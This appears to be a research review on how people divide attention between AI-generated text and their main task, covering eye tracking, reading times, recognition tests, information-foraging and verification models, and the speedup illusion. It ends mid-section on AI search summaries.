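# How people divide attention between AI-generated text and the task at hand

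## What counts as reading, skimming or ignoring, and how can anyone tell?

People often ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for text or computer code in the middle of another task. A programmer may need the reply to fix a bug, or an office worker may need it to finish a report, but reading it takes time away from that work. Researchers in psychology, software engineering and human–computer interaction have begun to study how people divide their time between reading and working, and much of the difficulty is in finding out whether people read the text at all.

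For example, the secretary of a student club might have to announce a day trip before the evening. She types the date, destination and restaurant into a chatbot, then goes back to her inbox, where she is waiting for the coach company to confirm. Seconds later, the chatbot has written a 400-word announcement with an itinerary, advice on clothing and a meeting time she never gave it. She can read it all, look only for the meeting time, paste it into the club's page without reading it, or close the window and write three lines herself.

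### Writing speed and reading speed

*From Tokens to Structure* (Su, Brasser and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5, a 2025 model, generates about 99.2 tokens a second. A token is the unit in which a model handles text, and OpenAI's rule of thumb is that one token is about three-quarters of an English word, so this is about 4,460 words a minute. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. The model therefore writes roughly 15 to 25 times faster than most adults read. The secretary's announcement takes five to six seconds to generate and, at the average speed, about a minute and forty seconds to read.

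The ratio is approximate because, as OpenAI points out, some models' output includes internal reasoning that the user never sees, so visible text can arrive more slowly than the raw rate suggests. But a model at half the speed would still produce text at least seven times as fast as its user could read it.

People can't close the gap by reading faster, either. The eye takes in text during fixations, the short pauses between its jumps. Brysbaert repeats a rough calculation by the reading researcher Mark Seidenberg that about seven letters per fixation and four fixations a second come to some 280 words a minute. Ronald Carver's older estimates are 450 words a minute for skimming and 650 for scanning for a particular word. The skimming estimate is somewhat uncertain, because Brysbaert finds no evidence for distinct reading speeds beyond the difference between reading and scanning. The model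 is about seven times faster than even the scanning estimate. For their own experiment, Su and colleagues slowed the display to one token every 200 to 340 milliseconds so that participants could follow code as it appeared.

### Read or unread, used or unused

The primary task is what the person is trying to get done, in this case organising the trip. Model output is any text or code that a language model writes for a person, including explanations, drafts and progress reports.

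The secretary skims if she reads the announcement quickly and unevenly and misses parts of it. She reads selectively if she studies the meeting time and deliberately skips the clothing advice. An onlooker could easily confuse the two, since the difference is whether she chose what to miss. She neglects the announcement if she doesn't read it at all, whatever she then does with it.

Uptake is whether the reader can later recognise or recall what the text said. Verification requires more than reading, because she has to check the text closely enough to find out whether it is right, perhaps by opening the coach company's last email. Overreliance means following an output that is wrong. She is under time pressure if a limit or timer leaves her less time than she would choose to take.

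Reading and use are separate questions, and they combine in four ways:

| | She uses the text | She does not use the text |
|---|---|---|
| **She reads it** | She corrects the meeting time and posts the announcement | She finds it too long and writes her own |
| **She does not read it** | She pastes it into the club's page unseen | She closes the window and writes her own |

Both cases in the bottom row are neglect, but the damage differs. If she posts the text unseen, she saves a minute and a half, but an invented meeting time goes out to the whole club under her name and the members have to deal with the mistake. If she closes the window without reading, no error gets out, but she loses whatever was useful in the draft, such as a reminder that walkers will need proper shoes. The remedies also conflict, because a general distrust of chatbots would protect her from posting unseen text but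 make her more likely to dismiss a useful draft.

A researcher who counts accepted outputs cannot distinguish people who edited the text carefully from people who pasted it without reading. Overreliance is no better as a measure of reading, since people can read a wrong answer attentively and believe it.

### Eye tracking

Eye trackers come closest to a direct record of reading. The one that Su and colleagues used sampled eye position 1,000 times a second while participants rested their heads on a support. At best it was accurate to 0.15 degrees, which at their viewing distance is about a millimetre and a half on the screen. From such samples, software picks out the fixations and adds up dwell time, the total time that gaze stays on a given area. (Researchers also use "dwell time" for how long a page stays open.)

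Gaze data carry information about reading. Word length and word frequency, for example, reliably predict how people fixate. But the same gaze pattern can have several causes. A long fixation may mean concentration or confusion, and Su and colleagues warn against mapping such measures one-to-one onto mental processes. They cite an experiment by Park and colleagues in which background styling in a code editor changed where novices looked without significantly changing how well they understood the code.

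*Fine-Grained Prediction of Reading Comprehension from Eye Movements* (2024) tested how well eye movements predict comprehension, using single questions about single paragraphs. The predictions were only slightly better than those made from the text alone. The paper leaves open whether eye movements lack the necessary information or current models fail to extract it.

Two years later, results had changed little. In *LEXIC*, Lee, Go and colleagues (2026) used 9,718 readings by 180 people, recorded with research-grade eye trackers, to try to predict whether each reader would answer a comprehension question correctly. They scored their model by AUROC, which is the probability that the model ranks a random reading that led to a right answer above a random one that led to a wrong answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Their small model reached 0.529 on new texts and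 0.554 on new readers. The best published methods, which add large pretrained language models, reach 0.56 to 0.63.

Those experiments used ordinary passages, whereas *Eyes Can't Always Tell* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested AI advice. Each of its 54 participants judged 12 factual claims true or false with supporting evidence on the screen. Four claims came without advice, four with correct advice from a language model and four with advice that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. A tracker followed participants' eyes, and they rated their confidence and mental effort after each decision.

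People made fewer fixations on the evidence when they had correct advice than when they had none, but their decisions were about as accurate (77% correct against 78%). When the advice was wrong, they looked at the evidence more than when it was correct, and 82% of their decisions were correct. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

Sun and colleagues also trained seven kinds of statistical model to predict from gaze alone whether a decision was right. Most of them were accurate about 79% of the time, but participants decided correctly about 79% of the time anyway, so always answering "right" would have done as well. This makes it hard to accept the researchers' interpretation of the score as a sign that gaze predicts correct decisions fairly reliably. On AUROC, where always giving the same answer scores 0.5, the seven models ranged from 0.49 to 0.62 across all conditions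 together. Models that used only questionnaire answers, such as age, experience with AI and general trust in technology, ranged from 0.58 to 0.64.

The study measured decisions, which don't always reflect understanding. A person can understand the evidence and still judge wrongly, or guess right on a true-or-false question without understanding it. Even so, the results give little reason to infer from someone's gaze on a passage that they understood it. The models did somewhat better at predicting how hard people found the task, with AUROC up to 0.69.

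### The pause before the next message

Eye trackers are rare outside laboratories, and many researchers have only timestamps. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 American adults discuss a political issue with a chatbot. The chatbot posed as a supporter of the participant's own party or of the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. To check whether participants had paid attention, Kim and colleagues measured reading time as the interval between a message's arrival and the participant's first keystroke.

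The median time per chatbot message was about 30 seconds, enough to read about 90 to 150 words at 175 to 300 words a minute. Kim and colleagues note that the speed per character agrees with an earlier eye-tracking study. The times fell as the conversations went on.

The interval is more an upper limit on first reading time than a measure of it, because it includes any time people spend deciding what to say or looking at another window. It also leaves out whatever they reread after they start typing. The participants were paid, and the conversation was itself their task. When people have a second task, researchers can add a reaction test, in which slower responses to a signal suggest that reading is taking up attention.

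The pauses may also overstate how much participants took in. When asked afterwards whether the chatbot had mostly agreed or disagreed with them, 26.6% of participants did not give the answer that matched their assigned condition. The figure was 46.4% when a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them. Kim and colleagues plausibly suggest that the polite tone blurred the disagreement. Someone could read every word and still come away with the wrong impression, and the timestamps cannot distinguish that person from one who skimmed.

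### Testing people on their own drafts

A recognition test asks people what the text said, instead of inferring from their behaviour whether they read it. This is awkward with open-ended writing, because everyone ends up with a different text. In *TraceMind*, Mei, Cai and colleagues (2026) solved this by generating a separate test for each person.

Each of 62 participants wrote one assigned piece: an announcement of a club trip, a post seeking a roommate, or an announcement of a lecture. They worked with a GPT-5.4 chat window on the left and an editable draft on the right. The draft had to be at least 1,500 characters long, and writing took 21.6 minutes on average. After each participant submitted the draft, software split it into single facts, such as the check-in time, and wrote a question about each fact, with one correct answer and three plausible wrong ones. Participants answered up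 to 20 questions, one at a time, and rated their confidence in each answer.

This gave 1,187 facts, each from a text the participant had just submitted. Participants recognised 881 of them (74.22%).

Some of the correct answers must have been luck. Suppose that a person either knows a fact or picks blindly among the four options. If *p* is the share of facts known, the share of correct answers is *p* + (1 − *p*)/4. Setting this equal to 0.742 gives

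*p* = (0.742 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.66

and leaves about a third of the facts not taken up, or between six and seven per person. The correction is this reference's own calculation, and Mei and colleagues do not make it. It rests on the assumption that wrong answers come from blind guessing, which is doubtful in both directions. Participants who gave the lowest confidence rating were right only 10.2% of the time, well below the 25% that blind choice would produce, so some wrong options were evidently attractive. If every guess had succeeded at that lower rate, the untaken share would be about 29%. If people could usually rule out one of the wrong options, it would be about 39%. The raw error rate of 26% is what remains if nobody ever guessed right.

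Other features of the study also limit what the figure shows. GPT-5.4 wrote and screened the questions, and no human checked them independently, so faulty questions may explain a few of the errors. Conversely, participants could have learned some facts, such as the hour of the lecture, from the instructions without reading the model's text. The participants were young, mostly experienced users in China. Recognising a fact minutes later also does not show that a person understood it, could use it or would remember it the next day, let alone that they had verified it.

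### Self-report and mouse traces

Researchers could ask people whether they took something in. In TraceMind, self-reported confidence tracked accuracy, which rose with every step of the five-point confidence scale, up to 92.0% at the top. But 102 of the 306 errors came with a confidence rating of four or five, and 36 of the 62 participants made at least one such error. These errors are a problem in practice because people who feel sure have no reason to look again. Confidence can also rise for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, both right and wrong advice raised it.

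Mouse movements, scrolling and clicks are easy to collect, but people often aren't looking at the pointer. In the webcam and mouse recordings of *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), gaze and pointer position were only weakly correlated on short answers but strongly correlated on longer ones, where people had to move the mouse to scroll.

Mei and colleagues checked such traces against their recognition test. A model that used the usual statistics, such as time on screen, scrolling, pointer activity and edits, predicted which facts a participant would recognise with an AUROC of 0.62. A model that used no behavioural data, only details such as the fact's wording and its place in the draft, reached 0.65.

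The paper's own system, also called TraceMind, did better, reaching an AUROC of 0.81 by following each fact through the session. It finds every passage in the chat and in successive drafts that expresses the fact, and reconstructs where each passage was on the screen at each moment. It then links pointer movements, copying and editing to those positions, and combines three separate predictions into one. The system had to count pointer movements near the text as well as on it. When the researchers counted only movements inside the exact box around the words, the AUROC for the part that used pointer paths fell to 0.53. The result also depends on a full record of the session and an external mouse, which all participants had to use.

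Participants were more likely to recognise facts from the chat if they had edited them after adding them to the draft. They recognised 67.7% of the facts they never edited, 76.3% of those they edited once and 79.4% of those they revised repeatedly. Editing may have fixed the facts in memory, or people may have edited the parts they already cared about; the data are consistent with both. Recognition was almost the same for facts they had copied word for word (73.7%) and facts they had rephrased (74.5%).

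## When is reading worth the time it takes from the task?

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, argued in a 1971 essay that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints much of the argument. Just as a large number of rabbits leaves little lettuce, Simon wrote, plentiful information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. Most of the cost of information therefore falls on the recipient. He used to suggest that his friends add their reading time to the price of the *New York Times*. The result usually alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel their subscriptions.

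Simon also argued that a machine that handles information relieves people only if it takes in more than it puts out. Caulfield (2018), in *Designing Organizations for an Information Rich World*, repeats his example of a foreign office whose teletypes fell behind whenever there was a lot of news. The office replaced them with much faster line printers, and apparently nobody asked whether the officials could read the extra dispatches. A chatbot that summarizes a long email thread in two lines meets Simon's condition, but one that expands the club secretary's date, destination and restaurant into 400 words does not, although it may still save her some writing.

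### Leaving a text when its yield drops

Readers with limited attention have to decide when to stop reading. Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, looked for an answer in biologists' models of how animals feed. Food often grows in patches, and a patch tends to yield less the longer an animal stays, so the animal has to weigh the food left there against the time it takes to reach another patch. According to Charnov's marginal value theorem, the animal gets the most food in the long run if it leaves each patch when its rate of gain there drops to its average rate across the whole habitat.

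Pirolli and Card treated groups of documents as patches and relevant documents as food. For someone with a primary task, though, the best alternative to reading on is usually returning to that task, so they should stop when the next second of reading is worth less than the next second on the task. This is close to Pirolli and Card's view that information has value only in relation to the task for which a person needs it.

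Under Pirolli and Card's models, readers should leave a text sooner when the most useful material comes first, because they collect it sooner. A short reading time can therefore be a sign of a good text. Readers should also decide whether to ignore a category of text by its value per second of reading, regardless of how much of it arrives. Pirolli and Card give the example of junk mail, which someone with better things to read should ignore whether one item comes or fifty.

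### A formula for when to stop

A simple formula can illustrate the trade-off. It does not come from Pirolli and Card, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that reading a text for *r* seconds brings a benefit of

*G*(1 − e^(−*kr*)),

where *G* is the benefit of taking in everything useful and *k* is how quickly the benefit arrives. The benefit climbs steeply at first and then levels off. Suppose also that a second on the task is worth *w*, so that reading for *r* seconds costs *wr*. After *r* seconds, reading brings in benefit at a rate of *Gk*e^(−*kr*) per second. This falls to *w*, and the reader should stop, at

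*r* = (1/*k*) ln(*Gk*/*w*).

If *Gk* is no greater than *w*, even the first second isn't worth taking from the task, and the best *r* is zero.

Let *G* be 10 and *k* be 0.1. When a second on the task is worth 0.2, the best reading time is 16 seconds, which gives the reader 80% of the benefit. At 0.5, the best time is 7 seconds, for half the benefit. At 1, it is best not to read at all. Partial reading and neglect therefore follow from the same rule, so neither skimming a text nor ignoring it has to be a sign of laziness. A reader who applies the rule to each paragraph separately will skim, starting many paragraphs and finishing few.

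Whether people should read more when the task is harder depends on how much the difficulty changes *G* and *w*. A harder task may raise *G*, because help is worth more, or *w*, because each second spent on the task matters more. In the 7-second case, doubling *G* raises the best reading time to 14 seconds, doubling *w* cuts it to zero, and doubling both leaves it at 7.

Reading time is also a poor guide to how much a reader gets from the text. If someone rewrites the text in the 16-second case so that *k* doubles, the best reading time drops to about 12 seconds, but the reader gets 90% of the benefit instead of 80%.

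In practice, readers have to guess *G* and *k* before they start. Pirolli and Card (1999), in *Information foraging*, call the cues people use for this "information scent". A heading or an opening line might be one. Foraging animals have a similar problem, because they can apply the marginal value theorem only if they have some idea of the average yield elsewhere, which they must learn or inherit (Eliassen, 2009). A secretary who wrongly expects nothing useful from chatbot drafts will close them unread, so she won't discover that some are useful.

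### How people skim

Duggan and Payne (2009), in *Text Skimming*, proposed that readers satisfice, Simon's term for settling for what is good enough. Under this rule, readers set a threshold for how fast they want to gain information and jump to the next paragraph when the current one falls below it. This is rougher than solving equations, which people are unlikely to do while they read.

In Duggan and Payne's first experiment, 32 students had a little over five minutes for each of two articles of more than 3,000 words, so they would have had to read 600 words a minute to finish one. They skimmed one article freely, but could see only the first or second half of the other, which they read at their normal pace. They then judged 54 statements about each whole article true or false. After skimming, they did better on the important statements, but not reliably better on minor details or on inferences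 from the text. Earlier experiments had found little sign that skimmers could favour the important parts, since faster reading seemed to damage memory for important and unimportant material about equally.

In a second experiment, students remembered about as much from a text containing only the first half, or only the second half, of every paragraph as they did from skimming. Skimming may therefore help because it spreads attention across the whole text, rather than because skimmers recognise which parts matter. Eye tracking showed that skimmers spent longer on the first half of each paragraph than on the second. Duggan and Payne take this as support for satisficing, but a reader who habitually reads opening lines would produce the same pattern.

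The formula above includes what a reader gains from a text but leaves out any false beliefs she picks up by skimming it. In the first experiment, students were more inclined to answer "true" after skimming, whether or not the statement was true.

There is better evidence that readers adjust what they read to their time and goals. Wilkinson, Reader and Payne (2012), in *Adaptive browsing*, gave students several texts about the heart, ranging from a children's book to a medical school textbook. Students with 15 minutes favoured the easier texts more than students with at least 30 minutes did. In another experiment, students with more demanding learning goals shifted towards harder texts. Most seem to have done this without comparing the texts first, because they spent longest on each text the first time they opened it.

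The adjustment is far from exact. In *Discretionary Task Interleaving*, Payne, Duggan and Neth had people divide their time between two sets of letters, making as many words as they could from each. Participants gave more time to the more productive set, as they should. But after finding their last word, they waited longer before leaving the poorer set than the richer one. The marginal value theorem requires leaving both sets at the same rate of return, which should have made the two waits about equal.

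### Ignoring, verifying or trusting

Foraging models mostly don't account for the chance that information is wrong. AI-generated text may be wrong, so a reader also has to decide whether to check it. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, analyses this choice for research papers, which AI has made much easier to write but not correspondingly easier to check.

Let *p* be the probability that a paper is right. Using a correct paper brings the reader a value *V*, using a wrong one does damage *D*, and checking costs *c*. The reader has three options:

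- ignoring the paper, which is worth 0;
- trusting it unchecked, which is worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D*;
- verifying it and using it only if it is right, which is worth *pV* − *c*.

Verifying beats ignoring when *p* is at least *c*/*V*. It beats trusting when the expected damage from an error, (1 − *p*)*D*, is greater than *c*, which means that *p* is below 1 − *c*/*D*. The reader should therefore ignore papers below *c*/*V*, trust them from 1 − *c*/*D* upward and verify those in between. Once *c* reaches *VD*/(*V* + *D*), nothing is left in between, and the reader ignores papers below *D*/(*V* + *D*) and trusts the rest. With *V* = 1 and *D* = 2, both of these limits are two-thirds:

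| Cost of checking (*c*) | Ignore | Verify | Trust unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | *p* below 0.2 | *p* from 0.2 to 0.9 | *p* of 0.9 or more |
| 0.5 | *p* below 0.5 | *p* from 0.5 to 0.75 | *p* of 0.75 or more |
| 0.7 | *p* below 0.67 | never | *p* of 0.67 or more |

When checking takes more effort, readers ignore more papers and also trust more of them without checking. If a paper has an 80% chance of being right, it is worth checking when the effort is 0.2, but at 0.5 the reader does better to believe it unchecked. If the chance is 40%, the same increase in effort leads the reader to ignore the paper instead of checking it.

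In Kuhle's model, as writing takes less effort, more papers compete for a fixed amount of readers' attention, so attention for checking becomes scarcer. As the effort of writing approaches zero, readers check as many papers as before, but the share they check also approaches zero, and they judge the rest by reputation alone. The trend reverses only if AI reduces the attention needed to check a paper proportionally faster than it reduces the effort needed to write one.

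Applying this to chatbot answers is an extension. The probability *p* would be the user's estimate of how often the chatbot is right about such things, which may differ between two facts in the same reply. The damage may also fall on someone else. If the secretary bears only a quarter of the harm from a wrong meeting time, her own *D* is 0.5, and at a checking cost of 0.2 she will trust the draft from *p* = 0.6 upward instead of 0.9. Real checks also miss some errors. Under Kuhle's payoff for imperfect verification, a reader who catches only half of all errors should verify only when *p* is between 0.6 and 0.8, even at the lowest cost in the table.

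The model also does not predict how much people read, because Kuhle sets the attention needed to use a paper at zero and counts only the extra attention that checking takes. Someone who "trusts" a text in this sense may have read all or none of it.

AI advice can discourage a check that would have improved the decision. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a person who sees the advice, decides how much more information to gather, and then acts. Advice can lower the average quality of the decision when the question has three possible answers, but never when it has only two. In their three-answer example, a patient may be at low risk, severely ill, or in a condition that makes treatment harmful. Without advice, the doctor would gather diagnostic information before deciding. Advice can make her sure enough to skip this step, although the information would have improved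 her decisions on average. The doctor in the model is perfectly rational and may still be better off overall, because the measure of decision quality leaves out the effort she saves.

### Glancing first, checking later

Readers can ease the problem by glancing at everything and checking only what looks worth it. You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, derives a limit on how much this can help. Suppose a person glances at *K* items and checks *B* of them, and that a share *q* of all items would repay checking. If she chose at random, a share *q* of her checks would pay off. Glancing first can raise that share to at most about

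*q* + 0.59√(*JK*/*B*),

where *J* measures, in bits, how much a glance reveals about whether an item is worth checking. Even a poor screen can help. If 5% of items repay checking, *J* is only 0.001 and the person glances at a hundred items for each one she checks, the ceiling rises from 5% to about 24%. The real gain can be much smaller. When the impressions from glancing follow something like a bell curve and checks are rare, glancing at ever more items helps only logarithmically.

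You is concerned with large collections of records, but a long reply containing dozens of separate facts poses a similar problem. The weak point is likely to be *J*, because an invented meeting time looks just like a real one, and a reader who skims the announcement has little reason to check it.

Wilkinson and colleagues distinguish sampling, in which a reader briefly inspects every text before choosing which to study, from satisficing, in which the reader begins without this screening. They describe earlier experiments in which most readers under time pressure satisficed. When the researchers supplied brief summaries of the texts, sampling became more common than satisficing, presumably because the summaries made a glance more informative.

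### Readers as optimisers

Resource-rational models assume that people make the best use they can of limited time, memory and attention. The most detailed application to reading is *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a simulated reader with three levels of control. The lowest level selects where to look within a word, the middle one which word to read next, and the highest which sentence to read or reread. Each level has access to only part of the text and keeps a running estimate of the rest. The researchers trained each level by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to maximize comprehension while minimizing time and eye movements.

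The simulated reader skips a word when it can predict the word well enough, and goes back when what it has read does not fit together. To test it, Bai and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 39 people as they read texts with time limits of 30, 60 and 90 seconds. With 30 seconds instead of 90, people read faster (192 words a minute versus 166), skipped more words (39% versus 31%) and went back less often. They also answered fewer multiple-choice questions correctly (59% versus 83%). The simulated reader's behaviour changed in the same directions.

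A good fit does not prove that people optimise, since the researchers choose the rewards and penalties, and other choices might fit other behaviour. But not every version of the model fits. When Bai and colleagues gave the simulated reader unlimited memory, its comprehension and recall were far better than people's. When they made it short-sighted at the sentence level, it kept returning to the first few words and barely got through the text.

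Those participants had a time limit but no second task. Modellers often use driving as the competing task. In *Simulation-based Optimization for Augmented Reading*, Bai, Zhao and Oulasvirta (2026) propose using simulated readers to improve text displays before anyone tests them on people, and one of their cases is reading from a screen in a moving car. The trade-off is easier to see in *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control*, where Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala (2025) model a driver looking for items on an in-car display. The simulated driver is searching rather than reading continuous prose, but faces the same decision about when to look away.

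While the simulated driver looks at the display, its estimate of the car's position becomes less certain, and the risk of not watching the road grows. Once that risk outweighs the benefit of continuing the search, the driver looks back at the road. The risk grows faster at higher speeds, which makes glances at the display shorter, and more slowly with lane-centring assistance, which makes them longer.

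Jokinen and colleagues first adjusted the model to fit a simulator experiment with two speeds, two display sizes and two kinds of search. It accounted for 89% of the variation in average glance length across the eight conditions, but only 53% of the variation in how far the car strayed from its line. They then compared the model, without adjusting it further, with 27,676 recorded sequences from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles. It also reproduced the effects of lane assistance and speed on glances in those recordings.

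The stopping formula above assumes that every second away from the task does the same harm. This is roughly true of a half-finished report, which doesn't change while its author is away. But when someone is driving, each further second of looking away is more dangerous than the last, so several short looks are better than one long one.

### The speedup illusion

All these accounts assume that people have a reasonable idea of the demands involved, including time. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people know how long a task takes with a chatbot's help. The 24 short tasks ranged from naming an Olympic medalist to summarising a long article. One sample of 401 Americans predicted how long the tasks would take. Another sample of 836 did the tasks, either alone or with a chat window running GPT-4o, a 2024 model.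 The researchers excluded wrong and careless answers before comparing times.

Task times with and without AI did not differ significantly overall, although people had predicted that AI would save them 68.5 seconds per task on average. Their predictions for working alone were accurate on average, but AI-assisted work took 58 seconds longer than they had predicted. AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks, though the saving was statistically significant on only three of the 24 tasks. When people imagined help from a highly intelligent person instead, they expected to save only 17 seconds.

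Reading accounted for part of the unexpected extra time. GPT-4o took under three seconds to answer, so people spent nearly all the time writing prompts and dealing with the replies, which took about equally long across all tasks. On a logic problem, however, GPT-4o tended to give long answers in formal notation, and people spent nearly two minutes more dealing with the answers than prompting. They had expected AI to save them more than two minutes on this problem, but using it added almost two minutes. One participant told the chatbot that its answer was "getting a bit abstruse" and asked for simpler terms.

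These results are evidence against the idea that people accurately estimate the time involved when they decide whether to ask a chatbot for help. They are weaker evidence about how people decide what to read, because Yu and colleagues assigned people to work with or without AI, and the time after the reply includes writing the answer as well as reading. No task took more than about five minutes, and AI could save time on longer work.

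People may also use AI to save effort rather than time. Participants who used AI rated their effort 0.6 points lower on a seven-point scale, and the difference was significant for 15 of the 24 tasks. Someone who finds thinking unpleasant could sensibly choose AI even if it saves no time. This would explain why people choose AI, but not why they misjudge how much time it saves. Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake saved effort for saved time. This is plausible, and participants who disliked thinking did expect larger time savings, but the experiment did not test the explanation directly. Experience does not seem to correct the error, since frequent AI users misjudged the savings about as badly as people who rarely used it.

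### Habit and fatigue

To include effort in the stopping formula, let each second of reading take *e* in effort as well as *w* in lost work. The best reading time is then (1/*k*) ln(*Gk*/(*w* + *e*)). With *G* = 10, *k* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.2, a fresh reader for whom *e* is zero should read for 16 seconds. A tired reader for whom *e* is 0.3 should stop after 7, as should a fresh reader whose task is worth 0.5 a second. Reading time alone therefore can't distinguish a tired reader, who needs rest, from a busy one, who needs a shorter text.

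Habit lets people skip working out whether each text is worth reading. Someone who has found a chatbot's progress reports useless may stop opening them, and by Pirolli and Card's junk-mail argument this can be the best policy. But habits change more slowly than the texts they apply to, so the person may keep ignoring the reports after they improve, or when one contains a warning.

Habit can also make people read too much. Simon thought his contemporaries had learned their attitude to information when it was scarce, and that some felt compelled to read everything that came into their hands. He considered this tolerable in the age of the printing press but completely unsuited to the age of the photocopier. A user with the same compulsion would read all 400 words of the club announcement with the coach company's email still unopened.

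Falling reading times are therefore hard to interpret. Participants in Kim and colleagues' chatbot conversations may have sped up because they were tired, had become quicker at the task, or had learned that the next message would contain little new. A break should bring reading times back up if fatigue was the cause, but would make little difference if participants had learned what to expect. In that case, an unexpectedly useful message might bring them back up.

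## How much of an answer do people read when nothing else competes for their time?

When someone has no other task, reading takes nothing away from work, so *w* in the stopping formula is zero. She should still stop at some point if reading takes effort. With *G* = 10, *k* = 0.1 and effort *e* of 0.3 a second, the best reading time is 12 seconds, which gives her 70% of the benefit. So people may leave the end of an answer unread even when they have nothing else to do. The amount they read then is the baseline for measuring how much a competing task reduces reading.

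The available studies only approximate conditions in which nothing else competes for people's time. Most participants read at their own pace, but they were paid to take part, and anyone paid a fixed amount per task earns more per hour by reading less.

### Answers to people's own questions

IFLLM, the dataset behind *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, contains webcam and mouse recordings from 1,336 tasks done by 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In each task, a worker picked a topic that people have usually heard of but don't know well, and asked a chatbot at least three questions about it. In about half of the tasks, the worker saw one answer at a time. In the rest, they saw two answers from different models side by side. Workers had to rate or compare the answers before they could ask the next question, and they summarised the conversation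 at the end. Software logged their gaze and pointer positions about ten times a second.

On average, workers focused more on the early part of an answer than on the rest. The exact spot depended on the layout. When two answers were side by side, workers looked mostly at the opening words of the right-hand one, but around the end of the first line and the beginning of the next few in the left-hand one. They quickly reached the end of short answers and then went back over them. They moved through longer answers more slowly and spent more of their time near the beginning.

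The slower advance through long answers doesn't show whether people read them more or less carefully. The researchers rescaled all sessions to the same length before averaging them, and even a person who reads everything at a steady speed uses up more of the session getting halfway through 600 words than through 100. The concentration of attention on the early part is better evidence of uneven reading, since steady readers who finished would have spread their attention more evenly.

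Workers also varied widely around these averages. Some read at a steady rate to the end, some read partway and then went back over what they had read, and some barely read the answer at all. The results depend heavily on a few people, because 27 workers completed 80% of the tasks.

Workers tended to read further into the answers they preferred. The researchers suggest that people are more likely to finish an answer they like, but people who read further may also find more to like. If the researchers are right, people often stop early because they don't like the answer.

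The data understate how often paid readers ignore an answer, because the researchers excluded many of the people who would have shown it. They flagged 39 of the original 83 workers because too little of their gaze fell inside the answers or because they viewed too little of the text. The cutoff for the second check was 0.3, on a scale where 1 means reaching the end of every answer. Some of the 39 may simply have had poor webcams. After reading the summaries that workers had written, the researchers removed 24 people, or 29% of the original group, along with 9.4% of the tasks. These exclusions make sense for the study's purpose, which was to predict which answers people prefer.

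The rules of the task probably increased reading as well. Workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation, and the instructions encouraged them to move the mouse to wherever they were looking. The minimum was not very demanding, though, because it averages 30 seconds for each of the three questions, including typing and rating.

De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, found a similar preference for beginnings with a different method. They blurred all the text, so their 300 participants had to move the mouse over words to reveal them. Each participant saw ten prompts and chose the more helpful of two chatbot answers to each. A word counted as read if the pointer stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds. Although the answers averaged only about 135 words and participants had been asked to read both carefully, they skipped the later parts more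 than the earlier ones.

They also reread something in 54% of trials. They reread the answer they eventually chose in 38% of cases and the one they rejected in 25%, which de Langis and colleagues interpret as a last check before deciding. People can therefore reread one part of a text and skip another, and you couldn't tell from total reading time.

Uncovering words with a mouse takes more effort than looking at them, so the blur may have made people skip more than they normally would. The pay may have had the same effect, because participants received three dollars however much they read, and the ten trials contained 3,000 to 3,500 words, which take an average reader 13 to 15 minutes. Participants were also choosing between answers, which a reader can sometimes do sensibly from a small part of the text, for example when one answer is far too wordy, while someone who wants to use an answer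 may need to read more of it.

### Gaps between messages in shared chats

Logs from ordinary chatbot use avoid the artificial setting, but they contain only messages and times. In *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that people had made public through share links on five chatbot services. The shared pages from two of these services, ChatGPT and Grok, recorded when each message was sent.

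On average, users took longer to send their next message after longer chatbot answers. The delay grew fastest among short answers and levelled off at about 4,000 to 6,000 characters (roughly 700 to 1,000 English words, or three to four minutes of reading). This might mean that people spend more time on longer answers up to about four minutes, then skim or give up.

The gaps are too long to be reading time alone. Even after Yan and colleagues dropped the most extreme 1%, the mean gap was 1,580 seconds (about 26 minutes) for ChatGPT and 931 seconds for Grok. An average reader could read more than 6,000 words in 26 minutes. Most of that time must have gone on other things, such as trying out the advice, writing the next question or taking a break. Unlike the paid participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment, people using chatbots at home or at work can leave and return whenever they like.

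Answer length also explains very little of the variation in gaps. Its correlation with the gap was 0.034 for ChatGPT and 0.021 for Grok, so a linear relationship with length accounts for only about 0.1% and 0.04% of the variation. People may still spend more time reading longer answers, but a two-minute difference in reading time would be hard to detect among absences that last hours.

The rising average could have other causes. Long answers may come up more often in large projects, where people have more to do before they write again. The levelling off is ambiguous too. Readers might have stopped reading, or they might have copied a long piece of code or a finished document and left to use it.

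The logs are least informative about answers that people don't read. The last answer in a conversation has no next message, so there is no gap to measure, and the logs don't show whether someone closed the window without reading it. The median Grok conversation in the collection had a single exchange, so at least half of the Grok conversations contributed nothing to the analysis. People also choose which conversations to share, and they are unlikely to share many that they didn't read.

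### AI summaries above search results

Many people read AI-generated text without opening a chatbot, because Google places a summary called an AI Overview above some search results. *An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 36 people in Melbourne looked at such pages. Most participants were under 29, and 26 had a master's degree or a doctorate.

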